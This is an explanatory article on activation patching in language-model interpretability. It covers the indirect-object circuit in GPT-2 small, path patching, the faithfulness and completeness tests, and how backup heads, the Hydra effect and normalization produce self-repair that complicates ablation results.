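# Activation-patching localizations that proved incomplete or uninformative

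## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. A researcher runs a language model on one text, saves the numbers that one internal part produces, and inserts them at the same place while the model processes a second text. If the model's answer changes, that part is involved in producing the answer. The technique and its variants are also called interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis, resample ablation and causal tracing.

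Two results made activation patching well known. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and listed 26 components that are mostly responsible for this behavior. Causal tracing, a version of patching for factual recall, suggested that GPT models look up facts in their middle layers. Later research found that the 26 components don't fully explain how the model picks the name, that their score depends on how researchers test them, and that causal tracing did not predict which layer to edit for the best results when changing a fact.

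### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. OpenAI released it in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it as a test case because it is tiny by current standards.

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes fourteen tokens, thirteen words and a comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every position.

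Twelve layers then process that total one after another. Each layer contains twelve attention heads (144 in the whole model) and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings over a mixture of what the stream holds there, in proportion to the weights. The MLP layer transforms what the stream holds at each position separately.

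Heads and MLP layers affect one another only through the residual stream. Each reads the stream, computes a vector and adds it to the stream, where every later component can read it. Changing one head's output therefore changes the input to all later heads, and part of the effect on the answer comes from the resulting changes in their outputs.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The Mary and John sentence should end with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2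 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but the average probability of the right name was 49 per cent because words such as "the" or "them" could also come next.

That gap is a reason to prefer the logit difference to the plain probability. A component that only promotes names over other words raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a second reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Components contribute additively to logits, but adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

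### One experiment, step by step

A patching experiment needs two inputs. The clean input is a prompt that produces the behaviour, here the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted input is an altered prompt that lacks the information needed to give the clean prompt's answer. Changing one word is enough, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "John" instead of "Mary".

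1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still calculated as Mary minus John. It should now be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero), discard that head's output and insert the one from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
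4. Record the new logit difference and see how far it has moved towards the clean value.

TransformerLens is a software library for taking GPT-style models apart, and its documentation includes this experiment. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* the average logit difference over eight short prompts is +3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. The two figures mirror each other because every prompt serves once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. This also cancels a built-in bias. As Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out, GPT-2 small adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence. The demo then puts each patch on a common scale:

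recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. If the patched run came out at −1.42, a gain of 2.13 out of a possible 7.10, the recovery would be 0.30. Repeating the patch for all 144 heads gives a recovery score for each, and L9H9 is one of the heads that stand out.

The same procedure works on larger pieces. When the demo swaps the whole residual stream at a single position, the swap has an effect in the early layers only at the third name in the sentence, the giver, which is the one word that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect shifts to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Nanda cautions that the patches track where information about the giver's identity travels, and that several different computations could be using it along the way.

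The scale can mislead, because a patch that simply broke the model, leaving the two names equally likely, would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately, to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong one's only fell.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching can only find components that behave differently in the two runs. In both sentences above, a name occurs twice and the next word should be a name. A component that detects only that some name occurs twice produces much the same output in each run, so swapping that output has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues wanted to find such components too, so they used corrupted sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

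Another option is to keep the words and add random noise to the key tokens' vectors, as causal tracing does. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with word replacement on the name task in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. With all else equal, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

### Noising and denoising

The experiment above is an example of denoising, in which the researcher puts a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and sees what breaks, which tests whether the behaviour needs the component's normal output. Noising is now the more common way to rank components by importance.

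Noising and denoising measure different things, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If component C needs both A and B to produce the right answer (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either restores the answer, but noising only one does no damage because the other is enough. A researcher who only noises components one at a time will therefore miss A and B in the OR case, and one who only denoises them one at a time will miss them in the AND case.

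Real heads can show differences just as large. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched L9H9 in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Denoising the head raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, more than for any other head in the model. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth in importance for the task.

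Patching results also depend on a component's place in the order of computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of every earlier step. A single strong denoising result can therefore come from a component at the end of a long chain.

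### Three ways to remove a component

Noising is a form of ablation (also called knockout), which means removing a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. Forms of ablation differ in what they replace that contribution with, and so in what information they remove.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes everything the component contributes, including any constant amount it adds on every input. Later components may rely on that constant. Zero is also an arbitrary value for the network, and Wang and colleagues found that the method gave noisy results.

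Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, which removes only the information that varies across those texts. For a head that copies names, the average retains the fact that the head was copying a name but loses which name it was. The choice of reference texts therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary sentences of the Mary and John type would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed intact.

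Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. When that input is a corrupted prompt, this is the same as noising. Resampling removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. The inserted value is one the model actually produces, whereas an average may not match the component's output on any input. But the inserted value also carries information about the other input. If it comes from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, a name-copying head will raise the logit for "John", and the measured damage will include that increase as well as the loss of the original signal.

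### From a patch to a claim

Interpretability researchers generally value such interventions above correlational evidence. The standard example of correlational evidence is a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A probe that predicts refusal well shows that those activations contain information about refusal, but not that the rest of the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, so that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activation and keeps the prompt the same, so any change in the output was caused by the change in the activation.

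In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to present a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour.

The most modest claim that researchers draw from activation patching is that a component matters for the prompts, corruption and metric they used, and patching supports it directly. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result does not show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

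Activation patching does not measure whether the patched site is the right place to make a lasting change to the behaviour. A patch overwrites one activation in one run with a value from a suitable second run. A lasting change has to work without that second run, usually through new weights that apply to every input. It also has to hold when the user rephrases the question, and it should leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Joshi and colleagues note that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the prompt.

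The strongest claim is that these components are the whole mechanism. Patching components one at a time cannot establish this, as the OR gate shows. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a separate confirmatory experiment that noises everything outside the proposed set at once, over a wide range of prompts, and checks that the behaviour persists. If it does, the set is sufficient, but other components may still do the same job in the full model, because a set with only one of two parallel routes would also pass.

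## The indirect-object circuit and the gaps its authors reported

Wang and colleagues tried to explain an entire behaviour of GPT-2 small, from the input sentence to the predicted name. To their knowledge, nobody had reverse-engineered a natural behaviour of a language model on this scale before. Many later studies of patching use their circuit as a test case. Their paper also contains the first evidence that the circuit is incomplete.

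### The task and the algorithm

Indirect object identification (IOI) means naming the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, and filled the templates from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so positions lined up across sentences.

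They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, each at one particular position in the sentence. These make up 1.1 per cent of all possible pairs of head and position.

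### Path patching

Patching a whole head measures its total effect, including the responses of later components, so it doesn't show whether the head writes to the output directly or acts through another head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to find the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. It changes what one head (the sender) passes to a chosen receiver while blocking the routes that run through other heads. The receiver can be an input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream.

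The method needs an original sentence and a second one with three unrelated names in the same template.

1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head again.
3. Run the original sentence once more. Give the sender its output from step 1 and hold every other head at its output from step 2. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
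4. Run the original sentence a last time, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it react, and measure the logit difference.

Because step 3 freezes all the other heads, any change at the receiver must have come from the sender through the residual stream and the MLP layers in between. A large fall in the logit difference in step 4 means the link matters for the task. If the receiver is the final residual stream state, the fall is the sender's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

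Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through a network. Their small example shows what it adds to ordinary patching. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. For an input x, the network computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each route to the output. Patching f₀ can't test the hypothesis that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, because f₀(x) occurs in two places and the patch changes both. Path patching puts a different input into the f₀ inside f₁ and leaves the other three copies of x unchanged. If the output doesn't change, the hypothesis holds for that pair of inputs.

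### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the end of the computation, patching the path from each head to the final state of the residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

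Path patching locates a head but doesn't show what it does, so the team ran further checks on each group. The three helpful heads gave the indirect object 59 per cent of their attention on average. The more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). The team also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called these three the name mover heads.

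L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers help the model hedge, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later identified the behaviour of both heads as copy suppression, which lowers the logit of a word the model is already predicting.

Wang and colleagues wanted to find what directs the name movers to "Mary" instead of "John". An attention head decides where to attend by matching a query, computed at its current position, against a key at each position it can read. The value at each of those positions determines what the head copies. Because the name movers simply copy names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task, the team looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. Path patching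 identified L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which attend mostly to the second "John". When the team patched the paths from all four heads to the name movers' queries at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" back to the first "John". The four heads are therefore called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

What the S-inhibition heads send turned out to have two parts. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other identifies the position to avoid. To separate them, the team replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from altered sentences. Sentences with random names in the same order carry the right position information but unrelated names, and they lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the two names in the opening clause, while John remained the giver, reversed the position information and took the logit difference to −0.99. With both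 kinds of information reversed it was −3.16, which means that the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the names are random. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

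The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values found four such heads, all acting at the second "John". L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John", and the team called them duplicate token heads. L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word just after it ("went"), as induction heads do. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", induction heads usually raise the logit of "B". They rely on a previous token head, which records at "B" that "A" came before it. Here the previous token heads are L2H2 and L4H11, but the induction heads' output indicates the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9.

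| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | send the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
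| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | contribute more once the name movers are gone |

### How the backup heads came to light

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once. These heads write the answer, so the logit difference should have collapsed, but it fell by only 5 per cent.

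They then repeated the search for direct effects on the damaged model. Heads that had previously contributed very little were now the main contributors, and L10H7, one of the two heads that normally work against the answer, now helped it. The team kept the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2 per cent and did not already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that it makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

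The eight backup name movers are heads that passed a threshold after one particular ablation, and they do not all behave the same way. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 closely resemble the regular name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 favours the subject, which is the wrong answer, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

*ObserverBench* (2026) reproduced the effect by removing whole groups of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found it: the direct contribution of L10H6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating heads already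 oppose the signal before ablation, which only removes that opposition.

### Faithfulness

A careful search had missed the backup heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for more systematic ways to test the circuit. They proposed three criteria, all based on F(C), the average logit difference over the test sentences when a circuit C runs by itself. To isolate C, they mean-ablated each head at every position where it isn't part of C. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

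A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, that is, if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, which is why the circuit is often said to recover 87 per cent of the model's performance.

As a baseline, the team tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads. It contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the previous token heads, but none of the backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so by that measure alone it is a better account than the full circuit, despite having half as many heads and omitting some with a large measured effect on the answer.

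This is probably because omissions can cancel out. The two negative name movers lower the logit difference, and removing them from the 26-head circuit raises it to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. Omitting heads that raise it has the opposite effect. A circuit that omits some of each can therefore have a logit difference close to the model's without resembling the model.

Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged over sentences, since a circuit can be too strong on some sentences and too weak on others. Averaging also hides the few cases in which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reran the 26 heads under mean ablation. The circuit scored 0.956 on a slightly different scale but repeated only 15.2 per cent of the model's mistakes.

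### Completeness

Wang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no parts and feed an OR gate. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, even though the model also uses C₂.

The omission shows up once a researcher damages both the circuit and the model in the same way. Remove C₁ from the circuit, and nothing remains to do the task. Remove C₁ from the model, and C₂ still gives the right answer. The completeness criterion turns this into a general test. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

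|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". If K is empty, the score is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is always faithful. The reverse doesn't hold, as C₁ shows.

Searching for a small, faithful circuit makes this problem worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one input to each OR gate. A method that selects for both faithfulness and small size will therefore discard backup routes.

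A full test of completeness is out of reach, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and each one requires two ablated versions of the model. Wang and colleagues instead sampled subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random. The circuit and the model stayed close.
- They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the name movers. Again the scores were small.
- They built subsets greedily. Starting from nothing, they drew ten random candidates at each step and added the head that did most to increase the score. Some of the resulting subsets had a score as high as 3.09.

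A mismatch of 3.09 logits is 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, which is coincidentally the same figure as the circuit's faithfulness score. The subsets that cause it are small. One consists of two name movers (L9H9 and L9H6), two induction heads (L5H8 and L5H5) and a previous token head (L2H2). Because the subsets found by greedy search mix heads from several classes, the team could not tell what the circuit was missing and left the question to future work.

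The 13-head baseline did worse than the full circuit on the random and class-by-class subsets, where the damaged model kept much more of its performance than the damaged baseline did. This is the evidence that adding the other 13 heads improved the account. But on the greedy subsets, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

Wang and colleagues reported both the backup heads and the failed completeness test in their original paper. They write in the introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", and they mention remaining gaps in the abstract. Readers who cite only the 87 per cent leave out this limitation.

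Some later researchers have replaced the completeness test with a simpler one, in which they remove the entire circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. Chen and colleagues also do this, on the grounds that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable results. The simpler test would detect the missing C₂ in the thought experiment. But it examines only one subset, the whole circuit, and Wang and colleagues found their mismatches by removing a handful of heads.

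### Minimality

A circuit could pass the first two tests by including nearly everything, so the third criterion asks whether each head belongs. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In other words, once K is gone, removing v as well must make a difference. Removing K first is necessary because of redundancy. In the thought experiment, deleting one part of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing while C₂ is intact. With C₂ gone, the same deletion destroys the behaviour.

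For the induction head L5H5, K is the other three induction heads. Removing them leaves a logit difference of 2.12, and removing L5H5 too lowers it to 0.97. The backup head L9H0 contributes the least of the 26 heads. With the name movers and negative heads already gone, removing it lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 per cent of the original 3.56.

The formula takes the absolute value, so a change in either direction counts. With L9H9 and L10H0 already removed from the circuit, removing L9H6, the last of the three name movers, raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. L9H6 therefore passes the test even though removing it improves the circuit's performance on this measurement.

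The criterion is also lenient because one suitable K is enough. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a head can therefore count as necessary even if it matters only after others are gone. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test on the connections between components. They added random, presumably useless connections to a circuit and checked whether removing one of its real connections did more damage than removing an added one. The IOI circuit failed this test. Two of the six published circuits they examined lost little when the team deleted a fifth of their connections.

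### What the authors left unexplained

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads, because only heads move information between positions. Every test above left the MLP layers running, so the 87 per cent is the performance of 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers. Removing the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, which means the model favours the wrong name. Removing any other single MLP layer does little, but removing all eleven later ones together takes the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues measured these effects but did not investigate what the MLP layers compute.

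The authors also list gaps in their account of the heads. They did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They had planned further checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads but ran out of time, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce a pointer to a position. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, they again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

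They named the nature of the position information as one of the most interesting open questions. They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of the subject, because adding words at the start of the sentence, which shifts every name but keeps that distance the same, left the logit difference unchanged. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this with a tool that splits a layer's output into simpler features, and found that the signal depended on whether the repeated name had come before or after "and" in the opening clause. The paper then replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain the circuit's induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names, different positions and a different distance, but the same order around "and", 93 per cent of the logit difference remained. When they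 differed from the original sentences only in having "alongside" in place of "and", 43 per cent remained.

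## Backup heads and self-repair

Removing all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5 per cent, so they would seem unimportant from that figure alone. Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for an ablated one, as they did here. Self-repair occurs in many models and on ordinary text, and it has several causes, some of which don't involve backup components.

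### Direct and total effect

Whether an ablated component was important depends on whether one means its total or its direct effect. The total effect, which an ablation measures, is the change in the output when a researcher changes the component and lets everything after it react. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all other components at their values from the ordinary run, so that only what the component itself writes to the output counts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) took both definitions from causal inference and compared the two effects layer by layer.

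Calculating a direct effect takes little compute. The residual stream is a sum with one term per component, and the step from the stream to the logits is linear as long as the final normalization scale stays fixed. A researcher can therefore apply that step to a single component's output to get its contribution to a logit. Only components at the final position have a direct effect, because components at earlier positions affect the output through attention heads.

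Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 logits. Resample ablation with unrelated text reduces that contribution to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

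The subtraction doesn't show where the 0.3 came from. A backup may have added it once the head was gone, or a later component may have been cancelling 0.3 of the head's contribution and stopped when the head was ablated. In the second case, the head's net contribution was only 0.2, and the ablation measured it correctly. McGrath and colleagues call such cancelling "erasure".

### The Hydra effect

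McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family of language models. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer one at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the word the model had ranked first.

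McGrath et al. expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since an ablation should also disrupt whatever relies on that layer. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top word, lowered it less after the ablation.

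Together, the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. The combined response matched the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in the changes. By that depth, almost all of it came from the MLP layers erasing less. The compensating attention heads, which gave the effect its name, matter more in earlier layers.

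DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason for GPT-2 small's backup heads. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training occasionally breaks a component by accident and so favors networks that can do without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

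Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time, a smaller intervention than removing a whole layer, and used ordinary text, which is more varied than factual prompts. Their main run used Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. They also measured other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they usually averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where that effect was largest.

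Ablating many of the later-layer heads in these models lowered the correct logit by less than the head's direct effect. The repair was partial, leaving a small but noticeable drop. It also varied between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's entire contribution on another, so that ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with a large direct effect, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, that effect had no clear relation to the drop caused by ablation. These data do not fit a general rule that late heads are 70 per cent repaired. The 70 per cent figure from the Chinchilla-type model is best read as an average for its middle layers on one kind of prompt.

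### Repair by normalization

Some heads in the last layer of the Pythia models also showed repair, although no later head or MLP layer could compensate for them. After these heads, the model only applies layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a scale S, and converts the result to logits. S is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector.

Suppose the ablation changes the scale from S to S′. The part of the stream that the head did not write is still there, but the model now divides it by S′ instead of S, which multiplies its logits by S/S′. Rushing and Nanda derive

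Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The second term is roughly the loss one would expect. The first is a gain whenever S′ is smaller than S. S′ is usually smaller because a head that promotes the right word tends to write in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it shortens the vector.

A small change in scale is enough to produce self-repair. If the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no component has compensated for the loss.

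For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found a ratio above 1 on 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero ablation shortens the vector most. For another head in the same model, it could even raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had been helping. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the scale during ablation, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

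Their estimate of how much normalization matters, about 30 per cent, is a share of the head's direct effect, averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributes most. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging because the raw values were too extreme to average. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism is substantial rather than as a precise quantity.

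Normalization contributes less to self-repair in the indirect-object task, where a normalization ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of about 3.5. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal of the name movers with the normalization scale frozen, and the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance.

### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining repair to single neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons lower the logit that an earlier head has raised, and do so less when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of L30H8 made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so the neurons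 that compensate most vary by token. Around 40 per cent of the neurons in the last layer also shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled, so the strongest neurons account for only part of the layer's response.

The best-understood example of this pattern is an attention head, the negative name mover L10H7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* describes what it does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

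The evidence comes largely from the head's weights. In a simplified calculation, the head attends most strongly to the word the model is predicting for 96 per cent of the vocabulary. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, the word it attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. Deleting everything the head does except these two operations left 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

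The name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 and its partner L11H10 suppress "Mary" in response. Ablating the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so these two heads can appear to help even though they work against the right answer. To measure how much this reduced suppression contributed, the team added up the changes in direct effect of all the heads after the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total.

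The backup name movers copy names, as the name movers do, but attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more. The team could not say exactly what in the name movers' output reduces this attention. Removing the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" made little difference to most of the backup heads, so those heads must respond to something else.

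The label "backup" may also be too narrow. Rushing and Nanda observed these heads copying names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. They tentatively suggest that many layers each refine a draft of the answer, and that the first head able to do a task also writes a signal that the task is done. They also list evidence against this explanation, including that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have substitutes.

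### Whether backup components switch on

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues now propose one. They argue that the compensating components always respond in fixed proportion to a signal, and that an ablation only changes the signal's value. A single ablation can't test this because it compares only two values of the signal. A component that switches on only after an ablation and one that responds gradually could give the same two measurements.

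They therefore varied the signal in steps, in four open models released in 2024 (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters). The task was to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. The team set these neurons to values along a scale λ, where 1 is the ordinary value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. At each setting they measured how much a later neuron or part of a head added to the margin, E. A straight line fitted well:

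E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, meaning they added more as the signal weakened. Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral is typical of the strong cases, with an intercept and a slope both near −0.4. It lowers the margin by about 0.8 in an ordinary run, by 0.4 when the signal is neutral, and not at all when the signal is reversed. An ablation that neutralized the signal would therefore measure 0.4 of "repair" from this neuron, even though it only ever opposed the verdict.

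The data count against a sudden switch but do not rule out smooth curves other than the line, and a slightly bent curve predicted the held-out settings better than the line did. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response the team checked, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary text. The different ablation may partly explain the gap, since a swap between matched prompts does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

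However, a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in ordinary runs. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in ordinary runs and about 0.1 once the signal is neutral, as one would expect of a dormant backup that takes effect gradually.

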